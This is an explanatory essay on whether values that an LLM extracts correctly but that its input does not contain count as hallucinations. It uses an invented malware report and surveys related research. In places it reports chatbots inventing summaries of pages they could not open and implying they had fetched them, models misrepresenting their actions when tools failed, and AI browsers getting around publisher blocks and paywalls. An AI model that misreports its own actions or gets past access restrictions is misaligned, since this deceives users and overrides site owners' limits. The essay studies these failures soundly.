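# Hallucination or inference: when a language model extracts correct information that its input does not contain

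## Can a correct answer still be a hallucination?

Information extraction turns a document into a record by filling a fixed set of named fields, such as title, date or author, with values from the document. Large language models (programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it) now do much of this work because they can handle documents that share no common layout. One way these models fail is by producing fluent, specific content that has no basis, which is usually called "hallucination".

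A model extracting data from a document can fill a field with a correct value that the document does not contain. Researchers disagree about whether such a value is a hallucination. Those who compare it with the document say it is, while those who compare it with the world, or with the model's training text, say it is not.

### A report without a title

The disagreement is easier to follow on a single record. Suppose that Northmoor, an invented security company, has published a web page about a new piece of malware (software that someone wrote to do harm). An analyst wants three fields from it: the title, the publication date and the malware family, which is the name that researchers give to a group of closely related malicious programs. The model receives this text:

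> Staff at two port operators received emails with a fake invoice attached. The first emails arrived on 3 March. Opening the invoice installs a loader, a small program that downloads further malware. We covered an older version of this loader in an earlier analysis. SHA-256: 3b7e91c4…a6d20f

The words "an earlier analysis" link to `northmoor.example/r/4471`. The string at the end is a file hash. A program computes it from the contents of a file, always at the same length (64 characters for this type, shortened above), and analysts use it to identify that file. They call technical traces of this sort, along with the domains and IP addresses that an attacker used, indicators of compromise. The page itself sits at this address:

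`northmoor.example/research/2025/03/new-loader-targets-baltic-port-operators`

The text doesn't include the headline, publication date or malware family name, but all three exist. The headline is "New Loader Targets Baltic Port Operators", Northmoor published the page on 18 March 2025, and the family is Brinelatch (also an invented name). A model that returned those three values would produce a fully correct record, even though none of them appear in the text.

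### Where the input ends

Whether the title is missing depends on what counts as the input. Here, "input" means everything the model receives for one task: the instructions, the document text, and any web addresses, markup or tool results.

The last part of the page's address, which web developers call the slug, spells out Northmoor's headline in lower case with hyphens, and the part before it gives the year and month. The title and month don't appear in the visible text, but they are in the input if the software that calls the model passes the address too. The same applies to markup, the code that tells a browser how to display the page, which commonly repeats the headline for the browser tab and may carry a date in machine-readable form. A PDF of the report would instead have file metadata, such as a title and a creation date, although that date may only record when somebody exported the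 file. If the model can open web pages or query a threat database, the results also become part of the input.

A cleaning program often strips menus, advertisements and code from a web page before the model receives it, so that the model has less to process. Such a program could easily have removed Northmoor's headline and date line by treating the top of the page as decoration. The removal is hard to notice afterwards because the title still appears in a browser. A reader who finds the title on the web page and an annotator who marks it as unsupported by the cleaned text can both be right, because they are checking the same record against different inputs.

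Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every judgement about hallucination presupposes a reference world (what counts as true for the task), a view function (which part of that world the model can observe) and a conflict policy (which source wins when two disagree). An evaluator can then label each claim in an output true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their opening example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that "he is fictional and has no real address". A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering would not, because it is true of the real world.

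In these terms, the cleaning step shrinks the model's view of Northmoor's page but leaves the reference world unchanged. However, the framework is oddly lenient towards unstated values. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model gives a fictional country a population of two million, and the claim counts as unknown rather than false because no document settles it. By the same rule, "Brinelatch", judged against Northmoor's text alone, would be unknown and therefore not a hallucination, and so would a wrong family name. An evaluator could prevent this by declaring the document complete, so that anything it lacks counts as false. Liu and colleagues stipulate completeness in their summarisation example, but none of the claims they test there merely adds information that the document lacks.

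### What researchers compare the answer with

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on summarisation that predates chatbots. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a summary hallucinated if any of its wording lacked support in the source document. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that is not there. Neither definition depends on whether the wording is true. If a model gave 3 March as the publication date of Northmoor's report, that would be intrinsic, because the date is in the text but belongs to the first emails. Any family name, including Brinelatch, would be extrinsic.

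Maynez and colleagues exempt paraphrases and anything that a reader can infer from the document, and one of their own examples shows how much this exemption matters for extraction. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and both a language model and the BBC's own summary placed the election in 2016. The article does not contain the year, so "2016" is an extrinsic hallucination under the annotators' scheme, even though it is true. But the article, which dates from 2015, says that the sitting mayor would step down "next year". If the input had included the article's date, a reader could have inferred the year, and "2016" would have counted as faithful.

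Their experiment covered 500 BBC articles. Three annotators marked unsupported wording in one-sentence summaries from four systems and in the articles' opening sentences, which BBC journalists had written. Between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination. So did 77% of the journalists' sentences, because a BBC opening sentence introduces the article and often contains facts that the rest does not repeat. In a second round, the annotators checked the systems' hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google, and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. For the best system, 7.8% of summaries were unfaithful yet true. These systems are obsolete, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. The journalists' figure is still relevant because it shows that, by this definition, competent people who know their subject hallucinate about as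 often as those systems did.

Maynez and colleagues called a true addition a "factual hallucination". They noted that the field had no consensus on whether to tolerate such additions, and they favoured tolerating them in summaries where they help. They also needed the term "factuality" alongside "faithfulness". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the definitions many researchers now use, with faithfulness meaning agreement with the source that the model received and factuality meaning agreement with the facts. The survey notes that the terms can still be confused, since some authors treat the source itself as the fact, which makes the two mean the same thing. Like Maynez and colleagues, the survey treats world knowledge as the fact.

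A summary can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries on which automatic hallucination detectors disagreed, gives the example of a summary that calls water odourless when the source passage claims it has a smell. The paper introduced the label "benign" for hallucinations that world knowledge or reasoning supports and that a reader would accept. Its annotators, half of whom had published on hallucination, found it hard to agree on borderline cases. Their agreement on the clear-cut labels was 0.748, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it fell to 0.58 when they had to separate questionable cases from the rest.

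For extraction, a single name, place, date or number is a more useful unit than a whole summary because it is about the size of a field. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled 2,838 such entities in 800 summaries that the model BART wrote of BBC articles. They did not count an entity as a hallucination if the source entailed it. If the source did not, they searched Wikipedia or Google, and labelled the entity factual if they could confirm it and non-factual if they could not, including when they found no evidence either way. They put entities that misused something in the source, such as a figure from a different event, in a separate category called intrinsic.

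About 68% of the entities were in or followed from the source, 15.5% were factual hallucinations, 14.8% were non-factual and 1.9% were intrinsic. Slightly more than half of the entities that BART had added from outside the article were true (441 of 862). That is far from the "over 90% wrong" of the year before. Part of the gap is probably because BART is a stronger model, and part must be because of the unit of judgement. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so a single false detail made a summary count as wrong. For example, the model that correctly added "2016" also renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin".

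The best-known example from Cao and colleagues is an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker", which BART summarized using "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article contains neither the office nor the first name, but both are correct. Cao and colleagues thought such additions might be statistically detectable, so they computed the probability of an entity given only the rest of the summary, and again given the source as well. They reasoned that the source should barely change the probability of a false entity but should raise that of a true one, even if the source doesn't contain the words. For example, a speech to the European Parliament by a Mr Juncker makes "Jean-Claude" likely. A simple classifier that used the two probabilities and a check on whether the entity appears in the source judged factuality correctly 91% of the time, compared with 81% for word overlap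 alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) divides hallucinations differently. A closed-domain hallucination is information that a model adds after being told to use only a given context. An open-domain hallucination is confident false information about the world, given without reference to a particular context. Only the second definition requires the information to be false, so the instructions can determine whether a correct value counts as a hallucination. "Brinelatch" is a closed-domain hallucination if the analyst's prompt restricts the model to the page, but it is not a hallucination of either kind if the prompt asks which family the report describes. Closed-domain hallucinations are also easier to deal with. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that some open-domain errors are statistically unavoidable for a certain class of models. It finds no such argument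 for closed-domain errors, because anyone who can check outputs against their source can filter out the ones that add information.

A model's output can also be compared with its training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to, whether in training or in its input, and uses "factuality" for agreement with an outside authority. Under this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. The paper also redefines the older term "extrinsic hallucination" to mean one that conflicts with the training data. If a model's training data included coverage of Brinelatch, supplying the name from memory would not be an extrinsic hallucination in this sense. It might still be an intrinsic one, because that category includes content that the input does not support, even if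 the input does not contradict it. The categories fit free question answering and summarisation better than extraction, where a model can draw on both a document and its memory.

In practice, an evaluator also seldom knows exactly what was in the training data. Bang and colleagues assume that Wikipedia was, and generate 5,000 short questions from it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o declined to answer 4% of these and got 45% of the rest wrong. They count those wrong answers as hallucinations because the right ones were available in training. An evaluator can't assume the same about the contents of a new threat report.

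None of this would matter much if the definitions gave similar results in practice. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show that they do not. They write two criteria for an answer that an evaluator compares with a reference R:

- Faithfulness: the answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c.
- Factual correctness: the answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific claim that is false.

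R ⊨ c means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c means that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts the claim. A correct answer with a true addition is a case of R ⊭ c, because the reference does not give sufficient evidence for the addition.

Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions by the second criterion, then had seven language models label them under differently worded prompts. With a faithfulness-style prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of the 300 answers from one model and missed only one real error. With a factual-correctness prompt, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13. Claude Opus 4.7's wrong flags fell only from 27 to 17, so the effect depends on how each judge interprets a loosely worded criterion. When the researchers removed the elaborations from a set of answers and ran the faithfulness prompt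 again, the rate of wrong flags fell from 53% to 23%. The references in this study were short model answers to quiz-like questions, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target when there is a source document, as in extraction. Still, their result means that a reported hallucination rate can't be interpreted without knowing which of the two criteria the judge applied.

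### Support and truth in one table

The dispute over the word "hallucination" matters less once we separate two questions. The first is whether the input supports the value, either by stating it or by stating something that implies it. The second is whether the value is true. The table classifies values for Northmoor's record by both questions, assuming the model received the text and the page's address and had no tools.

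| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "New Loader Targets Baltic Port Operators"; "March 2025" | "June 2025", if Northmoor had moved the page to a 2025/06 address |
| Unsupported | "Brinelatch"; "18 March 2025" | "Emotet" (a real family, unconnected with this loader); "3 March 2025" |

The title belongs in the top row only on a reasonable reading of "follows from", because a slug loses capitals and punctuation, and an editor may change a headline after the software has made the slug. The address supports the month but not the day, so a model that returns the full date has gone beyond its evidence even though the date is right. The top-right entry needs a small change to the example, because nothing in Northmoor's page is wrong. It represents faithful copying of a source that is wrong, which a check for support will always pass.

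Changing the input can move a value between rows of the table, but not between columns. If the software had passed the page's original date line to the model, "18 March 2025" would move to the top row and be as true as before.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) separates support from truth because an evaluator checks them differently. Checking whether an answer is supported takes only the answer and the evidence. Whether it is true depends on facts outside the model, and in the worst case no signal inside the model can certify it. Karpowicz calls an answer that goes beyond its evidence but is still correct a "lucky hallucination".

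Papers use different terms for a correct answer that the source does not support, and one term has conflicting meanings. Maynez and Cao and their colleagues called such an answer a "factual hallucination". *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deals with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and the model answers from them, and it uses "factual hallucination" to mean a wrong answer. It calls any unsupported answer, right or wrong, a "grounding violation". *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses a plainer label for the true and unsupported case, "Correct but Unsupported". In its example, a model has a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet* and correctly answers that Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. A user cannot verify that answer from the source, and answering from memory will produce errors wherever the model's memory is wrong.

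*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) has a table much like the one above, but its rows sort claims by origin rather than support. Perez gave models a brief of computed facts about a neighbourhood and sorted each claim in their answers by source (the brief or outside knowledge) and by correctness. In a made-up passage about central Paris, "over 90 restaurants" is a reading error, since the brief has 79. "The Marais" is correct outside knowledge, since the district's name is not in the brief. "Three metro stations" is a hallucination, since the brief has nothing on transport. The restaurant figure counts as brief-sourced and false because the claim came from the brief, but in a table of support it would be unsupported and false, next to "3 March 2025". The analyst with the Northmoor record would also like to know where a claim came from.

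### Four routes to one value

A model can arrive at a true value that the document text does not state in at least four ways.

The model can infer the value from evidence elsewhere in the input, as with the title and the month in Northmoor's address. It can look the value up with a tool, by opening the link to the earlier analysis or by submitting the file hash to a threat database. It can recall the value from training, perhaps because the training data included news coverage of Brinelatch. Researchers also call this parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Or it can fabricate a value without evidence or knowledge and happen to be right. This is rarer than the other routes but not negligible across a large collection. If a model has only the month, March, and picks the day at random, it will be right once in 31 times. Over 310 such reports, that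 leaves about ten correct dates that nobody has a reason to question.

The table doesn't distinguish between these routes, because its cells depend on the value and the input, not on how the model produced the value. "Brinelatch" goes in the same cell whether the model remembered it or guessed it. The difference affects how the model will do on other records. A model with real knowledge of Northmoor's reports will do well on the ones it met in training and badly on later ones, while a guesser will do about equally badly on all of them. With lookup, the tool's result becomes part of the input once it reaches the model, so the value is supported. But an evaluator who kept only the page text and the finished record, without the log of tool calls, will find no support for it.

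The top row also combines correct answers reached in different ways. A model could return Northmoor's title because it had memorised the page in training, without using the address. Perez makes this point about tests of geographic knowledge, which score answers against the world and so cannot distinguish a model that used its brief from one that ignored it and was right anyway. Perez's own labels partly share this problem, because they depend on whether a claim's content could have been produced from the brief alone. A model that guessed "the Marais" by luck would still earn the label "recall". The test in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* has a similar limit. It uses questions whose answers the researchers have verified to be absent from the document collection, which rules out the possibility that the model read the answer there but does not by itself show whether the model remembered the answer or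 invented it.

A correct answer can also combine information from the document with the model's own knowledge. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) call a summary sentence "Out-Dependent" if the document alone does not imply it but the document and outside knowledge together do. They labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by a range of models up to GPT-5. About 74% were faithful to the document, 12% were fabricated and 9% were Out-Dependent, so additions supported by outside knowledge were not much rarer than fabrications. In one example, an article on a Booker Prize shortlist mentions that it is the prize's 46th year, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. The FaithBench annotators had all marked that sentence as consistent with the article. Ding and colleagues relabelled it because getting from "46th" to "2014" requires knowing that the first prize was in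 1969, which the article does not say and the model must supply from memory.

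## What can a model get from a web address, with and without opening it?

In the Northmoor record, the model can get the headline and the month of publication only from the page's address. Some addresses contain less information. The table breaks Northmoor's address into its parts and adds the number from the link to its older report, `northmoor.example/r/4471`.

| Part | Example | What a model can infer | How the inference can fail |
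|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | `northmoor.example` | The publisher | The site republishes another company's report |
| Section | `research` | The kind of page | Sites use section names loosely |
| Date path | `2025/03` | The year and month of publication | The path records an event, or a move to a new site |
| Slug | `new-loader-targets-baltic-port-operators` | Most or all words of the title | An editor wrote the slug separately, or changed the headline later |
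| Identifier | `4471` | Usually nothing | The number happens to look like a year |

### Reading a title and a date from the address

Northmoor's headline is easy to reconstruct from the slug. A model can replace the hyphens with spaces, capitalise the words and match the page exactly. But "New loader targets Baltic port operators?" would have produced the same slug. So might "New Loader Targets the Baltic Port Operators", because some publishing software drops short words such as "the". The slug supports the main words and their order, and the model fills in capitalisation, punctuation and any dropped words based on how headlines usually look.

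The documentation for *Htmldate*, a program that finds the publication dates of web pages, uses a real blog post as its example. The post announced version 3.6.0 of the programming language Python. Its address contains the date path `2016/12` and the slug `python-360-is-now-available`, which omits the dots in the version number. A model that returns the correct title, "Python 3.6.0 is now available", from the address has also used its knowledge of how Python numbers its versions. Using only the text of the address would give the incorrect title "Python 360 is now available". The address also omits the day, but the program finds the full date, Friday, December 23, 2016, in a heading on the page.

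A headline can change while the address stays the same. *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet* (Willison, 2023) describes a chatbot that seemed to read web pages but could not. Willison changed "can't" in the title to "couldn't" in August 2024, after ChatGPT had gained a browser, and added a dated note to the text. A slug made from the full headline in March 2023 would still contain the old claim. The article now has two headlines and two dates, so a prompt that asks for "the title" and "the date" is ambiguous.

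A model can also get a date wrong by combining good evidence. If it combines the year in Northmoor's path with the 3 March date of the first emails, the input supports each part of the resulting date, but the date is fifteen days too early. A path may also record when an event happens rather than when someone wrote about it. The page for a conference in March 2025 may sit under `2025/03` even though the organisers published it the previous autumn.

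The address of Northmoor's older report gives the model a publisher and a number. If the model returns a title for that report without opening the link, the title came from somewhere other than the address. Some identifiers carry information for people who know the convention. arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, starts each paper's identifier with two digits for the year and two for the month. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that judges how new a paper's ideas are, for which it needs the publication dates of other papers. For arXiv papers, it reads the month from the identifier, so 2403 becomes March 2024. Otherwise, it searches the opening of the paper for patterns such as "March 2024", and uses a language model only if the other methods fail. It stores with each date whether the evidence gave a year, a month or a full day.

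That last detail prevents a common mistake. When *Htmldate* finds only a year and the user has asked for a full date, it fills in 1 January. Someone who later sees `2025-01-01` in a database can't tell whether the page was published on New Year's Day.

Programs were guessing the dates of web pages before chatbots did. One of them, *htmldate* (Barbaresi, 2020), contains no language model and searches a page's markup first, then its text. Barbaresi warned that the address is not a reliable way to date a page. He tested the program on 225 pages, mostly German, whose dates a person could determine. By the published rates, a fast mode that looks for precise patterns got 186 dates right and 20 wrong, and left 19 blank. A slower mode, which collects every possible date on the page and picks the most probable, got 200 right and 25 wrong, and left none blank. The slower mode therefore produced 14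 more correct dates and 5 more errors, and its output doesn't mark which dates are guesses.

The address alone can be useful evidence of a page's broad category. *Semantic URL Analytics to Support Efficient Annotation of Large Scale Web Archives* (2017) cites research on classifying a page's topic, genre or language without opening it. These classifiers choose from a short list, and words like "loader" and "port" rule out most of it. But those words don't identify the malware family, because Northmoor's slug would be the same whichever family the loader belonged to.

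### What ChatGPT did with links it could not open

In its first months ChatGPT had no access to the web, but many people believed it did because it would summarise a page when they pasted in the address. In March 2023 Willison tested this with four made-up addresses at Ars Technica, a technology news site. Two had slugs about Taylor Swift secretly being a panda and discovering a new breed of panda. ChatGPT refused to summarise either, calling them fictional. A third had the slug `Taylor-Swift-argues-for-science-education` under the date path `2023/03`, and ChatGPT refused again, saying the article was from the future. When Willison changed the date path to `2021/03` and kept the slug, ChatGPT wrote a full summary, in which Swift had tweeted her support for science education on the occasion of a teachers' conference.

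None of the four pages existed, and whether the model refused depended on how plausible the words and date in the address were. The refusals were as misleading as the summary, because they suggested that the model had tried the links and found nothing. Willison briefly wondered whether OpenAI had quietly added browsing.

Pixeljets' *GPT "summarize this url" prompt is broken, and I fixed it* (2023) describes how the developer who wrote it fell for the same illusion in a slightly different way. ChatGPT summarised an article that was only hours old, then rejected a broken version of the address in the same conversation, which seemed to prove that it was fetching pages. The developer then opened a new conversation, added "-sky" to the end of a news address so that it led nowhere, and got a summary. ChatGPT had no earlier exchange to compare this address with, so it could not tell that the address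 was broken.

GPT-4, released that month, sometimes replied that it could not open links and sometimes responded as its predecessor had. For the made-up 2021 address, it wrote that Swift had published an op-ed in Ars Technica. Both models' answers described her as arguing for science education, a topic given in the slug. The answers differed on whether she had done so in a tweet or an article, which the slug did not specify.

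Another of Willison's examples is harder to classify. Given the address of a Microsoft page about the Intel processors that Windows 11 supports, the model produced a list of processors. Some of the list may well have been right, since the training data must have contained a lot about Intel processors. But a user who took the list for the contents of that page would have been mistaken about its source.

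Microsoft's Bing chatbot could read stored copies of pages from its search index. When given the made-up Swift address, it found no copy and searched for the words in the slug. It said the article was not available, then summarised what other sites had written about Swift and education. That is a much better answer for a reader, but it is less useful for extraction, because a record with fields for title and date has no field for the warning.

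Giving the model a browser did not end the problem. *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* (Willison, 2024) relays a case from May 2024. Patel, the editor of The Verge, gave ChatGPT the address of one of his articles, and it returned an invented summary. The Verge's robots.txt, a file that states which programs may read a site's pages, barred ChatGPT's browser. As in 2023, the model could not read the page and made up a summary.

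### Addresses that the model composed

Models also make the journey in the other direction, from an article they know about to an address. In 2024 Nieman Lab, which reports on the news business, asked ChatGPT for links to well-known investigations by ten publishers that had licensing deals with OpenAI. It got dead links for all ten, alongside some correct ones. One request concerned *The Atlantic*'s story about Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that AI developers had used for training. These are the ends of the two addresses:

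- ChatGPT's: `2023/09/books3-dataset-ai-copyright-infringement/675324`
- *The Atlantic*'s: `2023/09/books3-database-generative-ai-training-copyright-infringement/675363`

ChatGPT got the site, section, year and month right, all of which follow from knowing the story and how the magazine builds its addresses. It got the wording and the number wrong. Somebody at *The Atlantic* chose the wording and the publishing system assigned the number, so nobody could work them out. The real slug is a string of search terms and not much like a headline, which also shows the limits of reading titles from addresses.

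The invented link redirected to a different technology story from September 2023 instead of producing an error. In another test, ChatGPT dated a 2019 *Atlantic* investigation of the film director Bryan Singer to October 2014, and the link it composed redirected to an October 2014 story about Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group. A program that followed either link would have received a real article with a title and date to extract, and no obvious sign that it was the wrong one.

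The web address of a *Financial Times* article contains only a long identifier, with no words that a model could get nearly right. ChatGPT invented an address for the newspaper's investigation of Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed after a fraud, and the address led to an error page. Identifiers in this format contain the time they were generated. The invented identifier is less random than it looks, because it decodes to 6 February 2019, which is in the month ChatGPT had given for the story.

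### When the fetch fails

OpenAI has since trained its models to say when a page does not open. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, acknowledges that earlier models would hallucinate information when a tool was unreliable. In training, OpenAI switched tools off or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for saying that it could not do the task. In tests with broken browsing tools, the older model o3 misrepresented its actions or reasoning in 61% of answers, and gpt-5-thinking did so in 11%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives rates of 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2 in a test where every call to the browser returned an error.

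A rate of one in eleven is a large improvement, but the same update reports a less encouraging result for data extraction. OpenAI asked questions about charts without including the charts. When the prompt set strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 54% under lenient requirements. GPT-5.1 attempted one about 34% of the time in both cases. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining to answer. This is indirect evidence because the test used missing charts rather than missing web pages. But extraction prompts nearly always impose a format, and a date field that accepts only a date is much the same kind of requirement.

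In more recent tests of commercial services, those of OpenAI and Anthropic typically reported an error when they could not use a page. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up their own websites, hid unguessable codes in the pages and asked AI services to report the codes. A service could answer correctly only if it had read the page. The sites' logs showed every request, so the researchers could also tell a new fetch from a stored copy. The results are reassuring, but the test addresses had an identifier where a news site would have a slug, so they gave the model nothing to build a plausible answer on, unlike an address such as Northmoor's.

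An honest report of failure can also be out of date, so an extraction program may record "page unavailable" after the page has been repaired. Chen and colleagues made pages return errors, repaired them, and asked again. Anthropic's service never requested a repaired page again during the test, which ran for up to about 11 hours, and kept reporting that the page was broken. OpenAI's tried again after about 25 minutes, but in 70% of those trials the answer still quoted the old error.

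A program can receive a successful response from a web server without getting the page's main content. Servers send a status code with each response, and 200 means success. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched 7,293 pages with a simple program that does not run the scripts on a page. About 60% came back with status 200, and 20.9% of those lacked the page's main content. Many were shells, with the site's menus and footer but no article. Others were tests for automated visitors, notices refusing access, or error pages. A language model labelled the pages, and a closer review of a sample suggests that it was somewhat too strict. On the portion of the data that the review covered, the estimated share of pages lacking main content fell from 25.5% to 20.0%.

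Zhang also requested random addresses that could not exist. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned status 200. The labelling model labelled 28 of the 172 responses as ordinary content, usually because the site had sent its homepage or a list of articles. So other sites also return real pages for invalid addresses, as the *Atlantic* did with the redirected links. If a model invents an address and then opens it, the log may show a successful fetch.

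Zhang found 86% of the unusable responses by combining three simple checks: the length of the text, a comparison with the site's response to a random address, and a test for redirection to the homepage. The checks wrongly flagged about 5% of the good responses. A language model that receives an empty shell of Northmoor's page is in a worse position than one that receives an error, because the log records the page as read and the slug still contains enough words for the model to write a convincing account of the page.

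### When the page opens

A model that receives a page may not receive all of it. Many publishers put the machine-readable headline and date in a block called JSON-LD, which browsers do not display. Chen and colleagues hid codes in such blocks, and the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI services never returned them, probably because the software strips out scripts, including JSON-LD, before passing the text to the model. Chen and colleagues found JSON-LD on about 40% of the popular homepages they checked.

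A model that opens a page may also receive an old copy. After Chen and colleagues changed a page, OpenAI's service began to give updated answers about half an hour later, while Anthropic's and xAI's could give the old version for a day or more. If Northmoor names the wrong family in the morning and corrects it at noon, a model that opens the page that evening may receive the morning's copy and return the wrong name, which the text it received will support. Anthropic's fetch tool reports when it retrieved each copy, which would show that this one predates the correction. The other services gave no such time in these tests.

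In *MOLE*, Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem (2025) measured how much opening a link adds to a record. They filled in about 30 fields by hand for each of 52 research papers that present datasets, including the dataset's size, licence and link. They marked each field 1 if the paper contained the value and 0 if a reader would have to find it elsewhere. The licence is the typical example of a field marked 0, since authors often state it only on the page that hosts the dataset.

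Seven language models then filled in the same fields. On the 46 papers in the test set, their average accuracy ranged from 60.3% for Gemma 3 27B to 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a second experiment, each model received its first answers and the hosting page, and could revise those answers. Accuracy rose for all seven models, including an increase of 1.62% for Gemma 3 27B.

The gain is small, but it covers all the fields, and opening a link can't improve a value the model had already found in the paper. The marks would allow a separate score for the fields that papers lack, which is the number that matters here, but the published gain doesn't separate them out. The form also requires exactly one licence from a fixed list, so a model that has only the paper can't leave the field empty. A few licences are very common, so a guess at one of them will sometimes be right. Each correct guess in the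 first experiment makes the benefit of opening the link look smaller, because the answer was already correct before the model had any evidence for it.

### When the value comes from a different page

An agent that can't open a page may look for its content elsewhere. OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, in October 2025. *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, found that Atlas seemed to avoid reading publishers that were suing OpenAI. When asked to summarise an article in *PCMag*, whose owner was suing OpenAI, Atlas assembled a summary from tweets about the article, copies on other sites, citations in other outlets and related coverage.

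When the reporters asked for an article in the *New York Times*, which is also suing OpenAI, Atlas summarised reporting on the same subject by the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post*, Reuters and the Associated Press. They got a summary of the article's topic rather than of the article itself, whereas much of the *PCMag* material had at least derived from the article they asked for.

Suppose an agent filling in a record can't open Northmoor's page, searches for the slug's words, and finds a news story of 20 March that names the loader as Brinelatch. The family is right and useful to an analyst. But if the agent also takes the date and title from that story, the date is off by two days and the title is the news site's headline. The agent read a source for all three values, but the date and title describe the wrong document. A syndicated copy can cause the same errors, and they are harder to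 notice because the text may match the original word for word under a new headline and a later date.

A model that is blocked by a website does not always make a substitution. When CJR's reporters also asked for the full text of a subscriber-only article in *MIT Technology Review*, the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity replied that the magazine had blocked them. Atlas and Comet, Perplexity's browser, returned the article. Websites can't distinguish these browsers from a person using Chrome, and the magazine sends the full text to every visitor, then covers it with a request to subscribe. Whether a page is "available to the model" can therefore depend on which of a company's products someone uses, as well as on the page.

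### Read, fetched or invented

Suppose a model receives only Northmoor's address and replies that on 12 March 2025 Northmoor reported a new loader infecting port operators in Tallinn and Riga. The address contains Northmoor's name, March 2025, the new loader, the Baltic and the port operators, but not the day or the cities. "Infecting" is also a stronger claim than "targets", the word in the address. Tallinn and Riga fit the address well, but so would Klaipėda and Ventspils, so the model can't tell from the address which cities the report names.

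A workable test for a value read from an address is therefore whether a different value should have produced a different address. The month passes this test, but the cities fail because the address would have been the same for other cities. In 2023, Willison advised sceptics to try a practical version of the test by altering an address that ChatGPT had apparently read and seeing whether it still produced a summary.

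Showing that a value was fetched requires a record of the request, the text that came back, and the value in that text. The model's statement that it opened the page is not enough, and neither is an HTTP status of 200. The text must also belong to the page that the address names, since otherwise the value may be correct for a different article.

When neither kind of evidence exists, the model either remembered the value or invented it, and a correct value doesn't show which. For example, if the log shows that Northmoor's server refused the request but the record still gives the date as 18 March 2025, the model either remembered or invented the day.

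## Can a model learn anything from a file hash without a database?

Northmoor's text contains one more lead to the malware family, the file hash `3b7e91c4…a6d20f`. An analyst can look up the full hash in a threat database and often get a family name within seconds. Without a database, a model can learn almost nothing from the hash.

Northmoor's hash comes from SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that turns any file into 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The older MD5 produces 32. These functions are designed so that changing one bit of the file scrambles the whole hash, and the only way to recover a file from its hash is to try files until one matches. If the attackers corrected a spelling mistake in the loader, the new file would still be Brinelatch, but its hash would look unrelated to the old one. A family therefore has no typical hash, and memorising ten thousand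 Brinelatch hashes would not help a model recognise a new one.

MalwareBazaar, a public database where researchers share malware samples, has an entry for a 74-byte script called `all.sh`. One of the hashes in the entry is 96 characters long, longer than the script itself. The entry also gives a "humanhash", `oklahoma-river-cat-island`, a version of the hash in words that people can compare by eye. It looks like a slug, but nobody chose the words to describe the script.

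The length of a hash suggests which algorithm produced it, and its presence in a report suggests that somebody had the file. Anyone with a candidate file can also hash it and compare the strings to confirm a guess, but the hash can't be used to come up with the guess.

A file's contents are much more informative than its hash. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) gave six language models material extracted from 1,195 programs, such as the readable text inside them and the outside functions they call, and had the models label each program benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown. The extracted material identified a program's malware family best, followed by the models' claims about that material and then their one-word labels. Each summary lost some of the information that identifies the family, and a hash loses all of it, keeping only the file's identity.

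A correct malware family name for a bare hash must therefore come from a database, memory of a page that contained the hash, other clues in the document, or luck. Northmoor's text has few other clues, and the fake invoice does little to identify the family because a great many loaders arrive with one.

### Looking up a hash

VirusTotal, the best-known lookup service, runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus programs and keeps the results. Anyone who has a file's hash can retrieve its results without having the file. *VirusTotal Result Comparisons for Honeypot Malware* (La Grew) recommends searching by hash instead of uploading the file when an analyst wants to keep the discovery of custom-made malware secret, because other people may look at any uploaded file.

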